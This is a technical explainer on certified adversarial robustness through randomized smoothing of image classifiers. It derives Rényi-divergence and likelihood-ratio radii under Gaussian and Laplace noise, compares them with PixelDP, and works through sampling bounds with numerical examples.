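# Rényi-divergence certificates for smoothed classifiers, and what accuracy under random noise says about adversarial robustness

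## Noise, adversarial examples and certified radii

Randomized smoothing builds classifiers with a guarantee against small, malicious changes to their input. It runs an ordinary image classifier on many copies of a picture, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common label. One can use that label's frequency to compute a distance within which no change to the picture can alter the result. One family of proofs uses the Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. The guarantee is useful only if the ordinary classifier is accurate on noisy pictures, which raises the related question of whether a network that does well on randomly perturbed pictures also withstands perturbations chosen by an attacker.

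### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier misclassify it. For example, a classifier might label an altered photo of a cat "toaster", though a person would still see a cat. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists attacks on spam filters from 2004 among the early cases. It dates the now standard method to 2013, when two groups independently found how to use gradients to create such inputs. The attacker computes how the classifier's loss (its numerical error) changes with each pixel, then adjusts the pixels slightly in the directions that increase the loss.

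There are several ways to measure how much an image has changed. In a grey image where each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1, the ℓ1 norm of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel.

| Change to the four pixels | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
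|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| +0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The two changes are equal in ℓ1, but the second is twice as large in ℓ2 and four times as large in ℓ∞, so a guarantee in one norm does not carry over to another at the same size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an ℓ2 perturbation of size 1.0 can change one pixel in an image by 255 (on the usual scale from 0 to 255), or a thousand pixels by 8 each. None of these norms tracks human perception very well, but they make the attacker's power explicit, which a proof requires.

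A failed attack is weak evidence that a classifier is robust, because the search may simply have missed a better perturbation, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*. NIST cites one group of researchers who broke 13 published defences with attacks tailored to each. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given distance changes the label, whether or not anyone has a good attack. Smoothing certificates are sound but not complete, in the terms that Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) use in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*. This means that the label of a certified input is stable, but the label may also be stable when the method does not certify the input.

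### The base classifier and the smoothed classifier

The base classifier f is an ordinary network that gives each input one label. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often when random noise is added to the input. Under this noise, f returns the most frequent label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. If f returns "cat" on 90% of noisy copies of a picture and "dog" on 6%, then g returns "cat", with p_A = 0.90 and p_B = 0.06.

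Gaussian noise leads to guarantees in the ℓ2 norm, and Laplace noise leads to guarantees in the ℓ1 norm. Gaussian noise adds an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to each coordinate of the input (each colour value of each pixel). Laplace noise draws from a distribution with a sharper peak, whose density at z is proportional to exp(−|z|/λ), where λ is the scale. Its standard deviation is λ√2. At the same standard deviation, Laplace draws are more often very close to zero than Gaussian draws, and also more often extreme.

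The smoothing noise is much larger than the attacks it protects against. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 typically has an ℓ2 length of about 194, while the attacks have lengths around 1. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random perturbation "drowns out" the small adversarial one, but it can also obscure the content of the image. A network trained only on clean images tends to do badly on noisy ones, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that its guarantees fall off sharply compared with those of a network trained with noise. The usual remedy, called noise training, is to train the base classifier on inputs with random noise added.

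The certified radius of an input is a distance within which the smoothed classifier's label provably cannot change. It grows as p_A rises and shrinks as p_B rises. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The definition requires correctness because a stable label can be wrong. In an experiment by Zargarbashi and colleagues on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories, 70.06% of images had a certified radius of at least 0.14. Certified accuracy at that radius was only 56.08%, so about 14% of the images had labels that were provably stable but wrong.

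Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) extend this point in *Position*, noting that an adversarial example can itself have a certified radius, so a certificate for an incoming picture doesn't show whether someone has already tampered with it. In their extreme case, a classifier ignores its input and returns the same label everywhere with probability 0.75. It has a certificate on every picture but is useless. This is a fair warning to anyone who deploys such a system, though it doesn't affect the mathematics. If the clean picture has the right label and a certified radius of 0.5, an attacker who moves it by less than 0.5 still gets the right label from g.

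### Noise accuracy, adversarial accuracy and the robustness of g

Noise accuracy, adversarial accuracy and the robustness of the smoothed classifier are easy to confuse. Noise accuracy is the probability that the base classifier f is right on a randomly perturbed input. Some papers call this probabilistic robustness, including *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark that scores training methods on both it and worst-case robustness. Adversarial accuracy is the share of inputs that f still gets right when an attacker chooses the perturbation within a stated size. The robustness of the smoothed classifier is a property of g, which is a different function from f.

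A classifier can be accurate under random noise and still be easy to attack, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the input is a single number x, and the right label for everything in the neighbourhood is "cat". The base classifier f also returns "cat", except between x + 0.01 and x + 0.02, where it returns "dog". Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, a noisy copy of x lands in that interval about 0.8% of the time, so noise accuracy at x is about 99.2%. Yet any attacker who can shift the input by 0.01 or more can make f fail. The smoothed classifier returns "cat" however far the input is shifted, because at most 0.8% of the noisy copies land in the interval wherever the noise is centred.

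The Gaussian certificate for g, computed from the 99.2% alone, would have a radius of about 1.2. This is valid but conservative, because g's true radius in this toy case is infinite. If applied to f, the same radius would be too large by a factor of more than a hundred.

How closely real networks resemble this toy model is an empirical question. Cohen and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe earlier work. Other researchers had conjectured that a network's robustness to random noise indicates something about its robustness to attack, whereas smoothing uses the network's robustness to noise to construct a new classifier.

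### Rényi divergence

To certify g, one has to compare two situations: noise around the original picture and noise around the attacker's version. Each is a probability distribution over noisy images, and the proof needs some measure of how different the two are. For two distributions P and Q over finitely many outcomes, with probabilities p_i and q_i, the Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ p_i^α q_i^(1−α),

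where the sum runs over the outcomes. For continuous noise, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum. van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, define it for all positive orders and beyond, but the certificates use α above 1, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, do. The divergence is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise.

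If coin P lands heads 80% of the time and coin Q is fair, the Rényi divergence of P from Q at order 2 is the natural logarithm of 0.8²/0.5 + 0.2²/0.5 = 1.36, which is 0.307. At order 10 it is 0.445. A higher order gives more weight to outcomes that are much more likely under P than under Q, and the divergence never falls as the order rises.

The formula is undefined at α = 1 and α = ∞, but the Rényi divergence has a familiar limit at each. As α approaches 1, it tends to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average under P of the logarithm of p/q, provided the Rényi divergence is finite for some α above 1. For the coins, this limit is 0.193. As α goes to infinity, the divergence tends to the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio. Heads are 1.6 times as likely under P as under Q, so this limit is ln 1.6 = 0.470 for the coins.

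Swapping the coins changes the Rényi divergence (at order 2 it becomes 0.446), so it is not a distance in the usual sense. Swapping makes no difference for two Gaussian distributions with the same σ or two Laplace distributions with the same λ, which is convenient for certificates.

The certificates need two properties of the divergence. The first is that divergences add over independent coordinates. For example, if each coin is tossed twice, the order-2 divergence between the pairs of tosses is 2 × 0.3075, or 0.615. Since the noise is independent across pixels, the divergence between two noisy images is a sum of easily computed one-pixel terms. With Gaussian noise, each term is proportional to the square of the change to that pixel, so the sum is proportional to the squared ℓ2 norm of the change to the image.

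The second is the data-processing inequality: processing the data cannot increase the divergence. Suppose someone tosses one of the coins twice and reports only whether both tosses came up heads. This happens 64% of the time with coin P and 25% of the time with coin Q. The order-2 divergence between the two reports is 0.594, slightly below the 0.615 for the full record, so the coins are slightly harder to tell apart from the report. No other summary of the tosses could make them easier to tell apart than the full record does. The inequality also holds for random processing, as van Erven and Harremoës show.

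Rényi divergences are nearly the only divergences with both properties. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) proves that every divergence that has both properties and is finite whenever the likelihood ratios are bounded arises from linear combinations of Rényi divergences.

The data-processing inequality also explains why the certificate does not depend on the network's architecture. Any network, whatever its depth, processes each noisy image into a label. The divergence between the label distributions for the original and altered images can therefore be no larger than the divergence between the two distributions of noisy images. This upper bound depends only on the noise and the attacker's change, not on the network's weights or layers. The smallest divergence at which the most frequent label could differ depends only on p_A and p_B.

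Other certification methods push bounds through the network layer by layer, and researchers often have to adapt them for new kinds of layers. Smoothing avoids that work but can underestimate the true radius, because a bound that uses nothing about the network except p_A and p_B has to hold for the worst network with those values. This is why the toy classifier above got a radius of 1.2 when its true radius was infinite.

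### Estimating p_A from samples

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated by running f on noisy copies of the input and counting the labels. Cohen and colleagues first draw 100 noisy copies to guess the most frequent label, then draw 100,000 fresh ones to estimate how frequent it is. Reusing the first sample could inflate the estimate, because the label may have been the most frequent there partly by luck.

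The sample share can still overestimate p_A by chance, so the certificate uses a lower confidence bound instead, and the standard choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound. In *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026), the bound for a chosen failure probability β is the value of p_A at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have probability β. The true p_A is at least that value with confidence 1 − β.

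Suppose 990 of 1,000 noisy copies get the label "cat", so the raw estimate of p_A is 0.99. With β = 0.001, the lower bound on p_A is about 0.976. If the true p_A were 0.976, a count of 990 or more would occur once in a thousand attempts, and it would be rarer for any smaller p_A. At 95% confidence the bound is about 0.983. A separate estimate of p_B is unnecessary because the other labels together have probability at most 1 − 0.976 = 0.024, though Li and colleagues do bound p_A and p_B separately, at 95% confidence, with a correction for making two estimates at once. In the Gaussian case, using 0.976 instead of 0.99 reduces the certified radius from about 2.33σ to 1.98σ.

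More samples bring the bound closer to the raw share. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies agree, the 99.9% bound is 0.989. But the number of samples also limits what can be certified, because even when all n copies agree, the bound is only β^(1/n), as Cohen and colleagues point out. That is 0.9931 for 1,000 copies and 0.99993 for 100,000, so using a hundred times as many samples raises the maximum Gaussian radius from about 2.5σ to 3.8σ.

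Each certificate therefore holds only with a stated confidence, because it relies on random draws of noise. At a failure probability of β = 0.001, someone who certifies 10,000 pictures should expect at most about ten radii that are too large. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a competing method with deterministic guarantees, considers even this rate too high for security-critical uses and adds that lowering it would take many more samples. The claim about samples looks overstated. When 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies agree, cutting β from 0.001 to 0.000001 lowers the bound on p_A only from 0.9890 to 0.9884. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy changed little when they varied the failure probability.

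The complaint about computation is stronger. Lin and colleagues say a tight bound usually requires 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per input, and even the smaller setup of Zargarbashi and colleagues uses 2,000. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to compute a full certificate for one ImageNet picture on 2019 hardware. Returning g's label without a radius is much faster. It took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the procedure returned no label for 12% of pictures because the leading label was not far enough ahead.

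## The ℓ2 certificate under Gaussian noise

A certificate needs a formula that converts the estimates of p_A and p_B into a radius. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) gave the first such formula in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Their method, PixelDP, also produced what they believe to be the first certified accuracy for a network on ImageNet. Later that year, Li and colleagues kept the same noise but replaced the privacy argument with one based on Rényi divergence, and obtained radii that are often two to three times as large.

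### PixelDP's bound

Differential privacy is a standard for releasing results computed from a database without exposing the people in it. A randomized computation satisfies it if changing one record barely changes the probabilities of the possible outputs. Lecuyer and colleagues treat the picture as the database and its pixels as the records, and they measure the change with a norm. The noisy classifier is then (ε, δ)-private at distance L if, for any two pictures x and x′ no further than L apart and any set S of labels,

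P(label of x is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(label of x′ is in S) + δ.

For example, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, a label with probability 0.50 on the original picture has a probability between 0.44 and 0.56 on the attacker's version.

The robustness condition follows from using this inequality twice. On the attacker's picture the leading label keeps a probability of at least (p_A − δ)/e^ε, and no other label gets more than e^ε · p_B + δ. The leader stays ahead if the first number exceeds the second, which rearranges to

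p_A > e^(2ε) · p_B + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

Lecuyer and colleagues state this for the network's average scores under noise, but label frequencies are a special case in which every score is 0 or 1. They also stress that δ is not the probability that the certificate fails, although people who work on privacy often think of it that way. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the δ term shifts each label's probability by at most δ, and the condition already includes that shift.

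The distance enters through a standard result about Gaussian noise. Noise with standard deviation σ makes the classifier (ε, δ)-private at distance

L = σε / √(2 ln(1.25/δ)), provided ε is at most 1.

Anyone computing a certificate can choose the ε and δ that give the largest L while meeting the robustness condition. For p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the best choice is ε ≈ 0.94 and δ ≈ 0.069, which gives a radius of 0.39σ.

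The appendix to Li and colleagues' paper omits the final δ from the robustness condition, which would then require p_A to be at least e^(2ε) · p_B + (1 + e^ε). No probability can be that large, since 1 + e^ε is more than 2. The omission is almost certainly a misprint, because the same appendix later compares the two methods and finds sensible radii for PixelDP.

The limit on ε is a weakness of the PixelDP formula because it holds the radius to 0.57σ even if the base classifier gives the same label on every noisy copy (p_A = 1 and p_B = 0). Lecuyer and colleagues certified 59% accuracy on ImageNet against ℓ2 changes smaller than 0.09, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Their network classified 68.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 77.5% for the undefended network.

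### The smallest divergence that can change the label

The Rényi argument starts with two distributions of labels. P is the distribution of labels that the base classifier gives to noisy copies of the original picture, and Q is the corresponding distribution for the attacker's version. Label A is the most frequent under P. The attack can succeed only if some other label is at least as frequent as A under Q. Li and colleagues find the smallest value that D_α(Q‖P) can take under this condition.

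For a fixed order α above 1, this means minimising the sum

S = Σ q_i^α p_i^(1−α).

The sum S is convex in Q and reaches its minimum at Q = P, where A is still the most probable label. So along the straight line from any successful Q to P, S never rises, and at some point A ties with the most probable other label. The successful Q with the smallest S therefore has A tied with another label. That label should be the runner-up, B, because swapping two labels' probabilities under Q lowers S whenever the swap gives the larger one to the label that is more probable under P.

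Now give A and B the same probability q under Q. Their two terms in the sum add up to q^α (p_A^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α)). This is easier to handle with the generalised mean

M = ((p_A^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α)) / 2)^(1/(1−α)).

At α = 2, M is the harmonic mean, and at every order above 1 it is closer to the smaller of the two probabilities than the ordinary average is. The two terms sum to 2q^α M^(1−α) = (2q)^α (2M)^(1−α), so A and B contribute as much as one merged label with probability 2q under Q and weight 2M under P.

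After the merger, the probabilities under Q still add up to 1. The weights under P add up to

T = 1 − p_A − p_B + 2M.

Hölder's inequality finishes the job. For non-negative numbers a_i and positive numbers b_i, it gives

Σ a_i ≤ (Σ a_i^α b_i^(1−α))^(1/α) · (Σ b_i)^((α−1)/α).

Take the a_i to be the merged probabilities under Q and the b_i to be the merged weights under P. The left side is 1, the first bracket on the right is S, and the second is T. Hence S ≥ T^(1−α), and taking logarithms and dividing by α − 1 gives

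D_α(Q‖P) ≥ −ln T = −ln(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M).

If the divergence is below this threshold, the most frequent label cannot have changed. The threshold is zero when p_A = p_B, because a tie leaves no margin. It rises when p_A goes up or p_B goes down, so it is safe to use a lower bound for p_A and an upper bound for p_B.

Hölder's inequality holds with equality when the a_i are proportional to the b_i, so the successful Q with the smallest divergence from P has q = M/T for the two tied labels and p_i/T for each of the others. For the picture that gets "cat" on 90% of noisy copies, "dog" on 6% and other labels on the remaining 4%, M is 0.1125 and T is 0.265 at order 2. This Q gives "cat" and "dog" 42.5% each and raises the other labels from 4% to 15%. Its divergence from P is −ln 0.265, or 1.33. The other labels gain probability even though the attacker only needs "dog" to tie with "cat". This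 is because "cat" has to lose nearly half of the total probability, and giving all of it to "dog" would make "dog" far more likely than it was under P, which would greatly increase the divergence.

The proof in Li and colleagues appears to have a sign error at this step. Their minimising distribution divides by 1 − p_A − p_B − 2M, where the last sign should be a plus. With only two labels, the printed denominator is −2M, which would give each tied label a probability of −1/2. The error does not affect the threshold they state, which is correct.

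### From divergence to distance

The next step is to find the divergence between the two clouds of noisy images. For a single coordinate that the attacker shifts by L, the product of the densities raised to the powers α and 1 − α has the exponent

−(α(z − L)² + (1 − α)z²) / (2σ²) = −(z − αL)² / (2σ²) + α(α − 1)L² / (2σ²).

The first part is a Gaussian centred at αL, which integrates to 1 with its normalising constant, leaving exp(α(α − 1)L²/(2σ²)). Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives αL²/(2σ²), which agrees with the general formula for normal distributions in van Erven and Harremoës. Rényi divergences add over independent coordinates, so the same expression holds for a whole image if L is the ℓ2 length of the change.

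The data-processing inequality connects the two halves of the argument. Turning noisy images into labels cannot increase the divergence, so D_α(Q‖P) is at most αL²/(2σ²). If that is below −ln T, the label is safe. Solving for L gives the certified radius

R = σ · √(−(2/α) · ln(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M)),

and since the argument works for every α above 1, one can take whichever order gives the largest R. This is the ℓ2 theorem of Li and colleagues.

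Cohen and colleagues restate the formula in their appendix, but they print the exponent 1/(1−α) as 1−α and attach it to the wrong part of the expression. At order 2, their version gives a radius of 1.55σ for p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. This cannot be correct, because they prove in the same paper that no certificate based on these two probabilities can exceed 1.28σ.

### Worked radii and the choice of α

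With only two labels, p_B = 1 − p_A and the threshold simplifies to −ln(2M). At p_A = 0.9 and α = 1.5, M is exactly 0.225, so the threshold is −ln 0.45 = 0.799. The noise divergence is 0.75 · L²/σ², which equals the threshold when L = 1.03σ.

The table repeats the calculation at other orders. Its third column gives the noise divergence for a change of length σ, which is α/2.

| Order α | Threshold for changing the label | Divergence at distance σ | Radius |
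|---|---|---|---|
| close to 1 | 0.511 | 0.5 | 1.01σ |
| 1.5 | 0.799 | 0.75 | 1.03σ |
| 2 | 1.022 | 1 | 1.01σ |
| 5 | 1.436 | 2.5 | 0.76σ |
| 10 | 1.532 | 5 | 0.55σ |

Raising the order α raises the threshold, which is the divergence needed to change the label, but it also increases the divergence that a given shift of the noise produces. For p_A = 0.9, the threshold levels off at 1.61 while the noise divergence keeps growing in proportion to α, so high orders certify smaller radii under Gaussian noise. The radius barely changes for α between 1 and 2. The exact optimum is near α = 1.47, where the radius rounds to 1.03σ.

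At p_A = 0.99 the best order is about 1.40 and the radius is 1.91σ, nearly double the radius at p_A = 0.90. In the two-label case, order 2 and the limit at order 1 both give a simple formula for the radius, σ√(−ln(4 p_A p_B)). For p_A = 0.99 that is 1.80σ, about 6% below the best Rényi radius.

With more than two labels, the radius also depends on the runner-up's probability. The picture with 90% "cat", 6% "dog" and 4% other labels has a radius of about 1.20σ. If we knew only that p_A was 0.9, we would have to assume that a single other label got the remaining 10%, and the radius would drop back to 1.03σ.

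### Comparison with PixelDP

Both formulas depend on the network only through p_A and p_B, so Li and colleagues could compare them without training anything. They used pairs of p_A and p_B whose sum ranged from 0.2 to 1, and for each pair they searched a grid for the ε and δ that gave PixelDP its largest radius. The Rényi radius was larger for every pair, and more than double when p_A and p_B were far apart, which they describe as the most common case in practice.

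Recomputing a few cases from the two formulas gives the same picture.

| p_A | p_B | PixelDP radius | Rényi radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.55σ | 1.91σ |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.39σ | 1.03σ |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.06σ | 0.20σ |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15σ | 0.23σ |

The ratio can be large even when the two leading labels have similar probabilities, as in the third row, though both radii are then small. The advantage shrinks in the last row, where 80% of the probability is spread over other labels. When the classifier is confident, the limit on ε keeps PixelDP's radius to at most 0.57σ, however high p_A is.

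A NeurIPS reviewer of Li and colleagues' paper suspected that most of its improvement over PixelDP came from better training, and asked how PixelDP's bound would do on the same classifier. That is a reasonable worry about the paper's accuracy curves, where both the training and the bound differ from PixelDP's. It doesn't apply to the simulation, where both formulas get the same p_A and p_B. So the improved bound accounts for a good part of the gain by itself.

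### Why more noise does not always help

The radius is proportional to σ, which suggests adding as much noise as possible. The trouble is that p_A depends on σ too. Heavier noise hides more of the picture, the base classifier makes more mistakes, and the lead of the top label shrinks. (Li and colleagues write at this point that more noise leads to a "larger gap" between the two probabilities, but their argument requires a smaller one.)

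The formula determines how far accuracy can fall before adding noise reduces the radius. With two labels and p_A = 0.99 at σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.48. Doubling σ to 0.5 increases the radius only if p_A stays above about 0.88. If p_A falls to 0.8, the radius is smaller than before, and if it falls to 0.5, there is no certificate.

Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten categories, training a separate network for each noise level. They used their own tight radius, so the values below are somewhat higher than the Rényi formula would give, but σ plays the same role in both. Each entry is the certified accuracy at the radius in the column heading, and the first column is the accuracy without any attack.

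| Noise σ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

No single σ is best in every column. Light noise does best at small radii, but its certified accuracy then drops abruptly to zero because 100,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most 3.8σ, which is about 0.46 for σ = 0.12 and 0.95 for σ = 0.25. Heavy noise can certify larger radii but greatly reduces accuracy on clean pictures, more than half of which are misclassified at σ = 1.00.

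PixelDP behaves the same way. On CIFAR-10, Lecuyer and colleagues built networks with noise suited to attacks of different sizes. The network built for size 0.03 had the highest certified accuracy up to a radius of 0.03, the one built for 0.1 did best between 0.03 and 0.14, and the one built for 0.3 did best beyond 0.14.

The choice of σ depends on which attacks the defender wants to rule out. Li and colleagues remark that the noise would ideally grow with the size of the attack, but the defender doesn't know that size in advance. The noise used in training also matters. In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues with σ = 0.50 at test time, certified accuracy fell when the base classifier had trained with a different amount of noise, and too little seemed worse than too much.

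Resolution also affects how much noise a classifier can tolerate. If a picture has twice as many pixels in each direction, a classifier can average every block of four pixels, which halves the standard deviation of the noise. Cohen and colleagues use this to show that one can double σ, keep the same label probabilities and certify twice the radius. But the same uniform change in brightness also has twice the ℓ2 length in the larger picture, so the certificate covers about the same visible change as before.

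### Allowing for sampling error

Li and colleagues say in their pseudocode that a single noisy copy is enough when only a label is needed, not a radius. That is doubtful, because the certificate covers the most frequent label. If p_A is 0.9, a single noisy copy gets a different label one time in ten, even without an attacker.

The paper describes a sample size of n = 100 as sufficient for the certificates, which rest on separate 95% bounds for p_A and p_B. If all 100 noisy copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A is only about 0.96 or 0.97, depending on how the 5% is split between the two estimates, and the radius cannot be much more than 1.5σ. Yet the paper also reports a certified accuracy of at least 51% on handwritten digits at a radius of 1.4 with σ = 0.7, which is 2σ. A radius of 2σ requires a lower bound on p_A of about 0.9925, which takes at least 400 noisy copies that all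 get the same label. Presumably that experiment used more than 100 copies.

The paper then makes a second allowance for sampling error. Li and colleagues compute the share of test pictures that are correctly classified and certified at a given radius, then multiply it by 95%, so a measured share of 60% would become 57%. The same NeurIPS reviewer found this confusing because it combines two unrelated kinds of chance. The 95% refers to the random noise added to one picture, while the accuracy depends on which pictures are in the test set.

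The objection is right. Let t be the share of test pictures that g classifies correctly and robustly at the radius in question. Only the other pictures can get false certificates, and on average at most 5% of them will. The measured share is therefore at most t + 0.05(1 − t) on average, so t is at least (average measured share − 0.05)/0.95.

For a measured share of 60%, this gives 57.9%, so the paper's 57% is conservative. For a measured share of 20%, it gives 15.8%, while the paper's rule of multiplying by 95% gives 19%. That rule gives too high a figure whenever the measured share is below about 51%, as it typically is at larger radii. The true error is probably smaller than this worst case, because a picture has a 5% chance of a false certificate only if its true radius is just below the one being tested.

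The simplest remedy is to set a much smaller failure probability for each image. Cohen and colleagues set it at 0.1% and compared their certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images with a properly corrected lower bound. The two curves almost coincided.

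## The ℓ1 certificate under Laplace noise

A defender can get a guarantee in the ℓ1 norm by replacing the Gaussian noise with Laplace noise. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. If each runs from 0 to 1, an ℓ1 budget of 4 lets an attacker switch four of them from 0 to 1, or change all of them by about a third of a step on the 0–255 scale.

Much of the Gaussian argument carries over to Laplace noise. The threshold for changing the top label depends only on the label probabilities, so Li and colleagues only had to recompute the divergence between the two noise distributions.

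### The divergence between two Laplace distributions

Suppose the attacker shifts a single coordinate by L. The ratio of the two Laplace densities is constant outside the interval between their centres, so the integral in the Rényi divergence splits into three easy pieces. The side where the numerator density is larger contributes ½e^((α−1)L/λ), the opposite side contributes ½e^(−αL/λ), and the interval between the centres contributes the difference of those two exponentials divided by 2(2α − 1). Adding them up gives

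D_α = 1/(α − 1) · ln[ α/(2α − 1) · e^((α−1)L/λ) + (α − 1)/(2α − 1) · e^(−αL/λ) ].

As α goes to infinity the first exponential dominates and the divergence tends to L/λ, the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio.

Li and colleagues give this formula with ‖δ‖₁ in place of L, where δ is the attacker's change to the whole image. This is exact only if the attacker changes one coordinate. Otherwise the divergence is the sum of h(|δ_i|) over the coordinates, where h(L) is the one-coordinate formula above. The certificate is still valid because it requires only an upper bound on the divergence, and h(‖δ‖₁) is never smaller than this sum.

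The function h is convex in L, since it is a positive multiple of the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, and h(0) = 0, since the two coefficients add up to 1. So h(s) ≤ (s/S) · h(S) when 0 ≤ s ≤ S. Setting S = ‖δ‖₁ and s = |δ_i|, then summing over the coordinates, gives the bound.

The bound can be very loose at a finite order. At α = 2, a change of size λ has a divergence of 0.62 if it all falls on one pixel, 0.40 if two pixels share it equally, and only 0.01 if a hundred do. The gap closes as α goes to infinity, because h becomes the line L/λ and the sum equals ‖δ‖₁/λ.

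The threshold also has a simple limit. The generalised mean M of p_A and p_B tends to the smaller of the two, which is p_B, so −ln(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M) tends to −ln(1 − p_A + p_B). The label is safe as long as ‖δ‖₁/λ is below that, which gives the ℓ1 theorem of Li and colleagues:

R = −λ ln(1 − p_A + p_B).

The Rényi divergence under Laplace noise never exceeds ‖δ‖₁/λ, so high orders increase it much less than they do under Gaussian noise. For p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified ℓ1 radius is 1.42λ at order 2, 1.60λ at order 10 and 1.61λ as the order goes to infinity.

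With more than two labels, the limit is not always the best choice. For p_A = 0.5 and p_B = 0.1, it gives 0.51λ, while order 2 gives 0.65λ. Li and colleagues optimise over α in their Gaussian theorem but not in their Laplace one.

### The same radius from the likelihood ratio

The theorem can be proved without Rényi divergences. By the triangle inequality, moving the centre of the noise by an ℓ1 distance r changes its density at any point by at most a factor of e^(r/λ), up or down. The probability of any set of labels therefore changes by at most the same factor.

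Apply this to the runner-up B, and to all labels other than A taken together. On the attacker's picture, B has a probability of at most e^(r/λ) · p_B, and A has at least 1 − e^(r/λ) · (1 − p_A). A stays ahead if

1 − e^(r/λ) · (1 − p_A) > e^(r/λ) · p_B,

which rearranges to r < −λ ln(1 − p_A + p_B). Call this the difference radius, since it depends only on p_A − p_B.

Applying the factor directly to A also gives a certificate. A's probability is at least e^(−r/λ) · p_A, and A remains the most likely class if r < (λ/2) ln(p_A/p_B). PixelDP's robustness condition reduces to this bound, which we call the ratio radius, when δ = 0.

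The ratio radius is larger than the difference radius exactly when p_A · p_B < (1 − p_A)². For p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the difference radius is 1.61λ and the ratio radius is 1.10λ. If p_A falls to 0.5 with p_B unchanged, the difference radius is 0.51λ and the ratio radius is 0.80λ.

With only two labels that condition never holds, so the difference radius is larger. When p_A is at most 0.5, the condition always holds. At p_A = 0.9, it holds only if p_B is below about 0.011. Both radii are valid, so anyone who has estimates of p_A and p_B can compute both and keep the larger.

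### A classifier that attains the radius

If a certificate uses only p_A, it has to take p_B = 1 − p_A, and the difference radius becomes

R = λ ln(1/(2(1 − p_A))).

We can prove that this radius, t, is tight using a base classifier that looks at only one pixel. It returns A if the noisy value of that pixel is at most t above the original value, and B otherwise. Laplace noise exceeds t with probability ½e^(−t/λ) = 1 − p_A, so the classifier returns A with probability exactly p_A, as required.

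If the attacker raises that pixel by d ≤ t, the classifier returns B when the noise exceeds t − d, so B's probability becomes ½e^(−(t−d)/λ) = e^(d/λ) · (1 − p_A). The factor e^(d/λ) is the largest that the likelihood-ratio bound allows. At d = t the two labels each have probability one half, and any larger d makes B the smoothed classifier's label.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) analyzes this one-pixel case and cautions that it doesn't prove the certificate for changes in other directions. The likelihood-ratio argument proves it for those too, because the triangle inequality holds in every direction. So every ℓ1 change smaller than t is safe for every classifier with this p_A, and a change slightly larger than t is unsafe for at least one such classifier.

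Teng, Lee and Yuan (2020) had derived the same radius with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, recover it by optimisation. They consider every function that maps images to values between 0 and 1 and has the average p_A under the original noise, and look for the lowest average it could have under the shifted noise. For p_A of at least ½, the answer is

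- 1 − e^(r/λ) · (1 − p_A), as long as this is at least ½
- e^(−r/λ) / (4(1 − p_A)), for larger r.

The likelihood-ratio argument above used only the first expression. That is enough with two labels, because A loses its lead when its probability drops to ½. With more labels, A can still lead with a probability well below ½, so the second expression matters. For p_A = 0.9 and r = 2λ, the second expression guarantees A a probability of at least 0.34, while the first would guarantee only 0.26.

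Combining the second expression with the bound e^(r/λ) · p_B for the runner-up gives a radius of (λ/2) ln(1/(4 p_B (1 − p_A))) for p_A ≥ ½. This radius is at least as large as both the difference radius and the ratio radius. It is tight because a classifier that depends on a single pixel attains it. That classifier returns A at low pixel values, B at high values and the other labels in between. For p_A < ½, the ratio radius is tight by the same construction.

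| p_A | p_B | Difference radius | Ratio radius | Tight radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.61λ | 1.10λ | 1.61λ |
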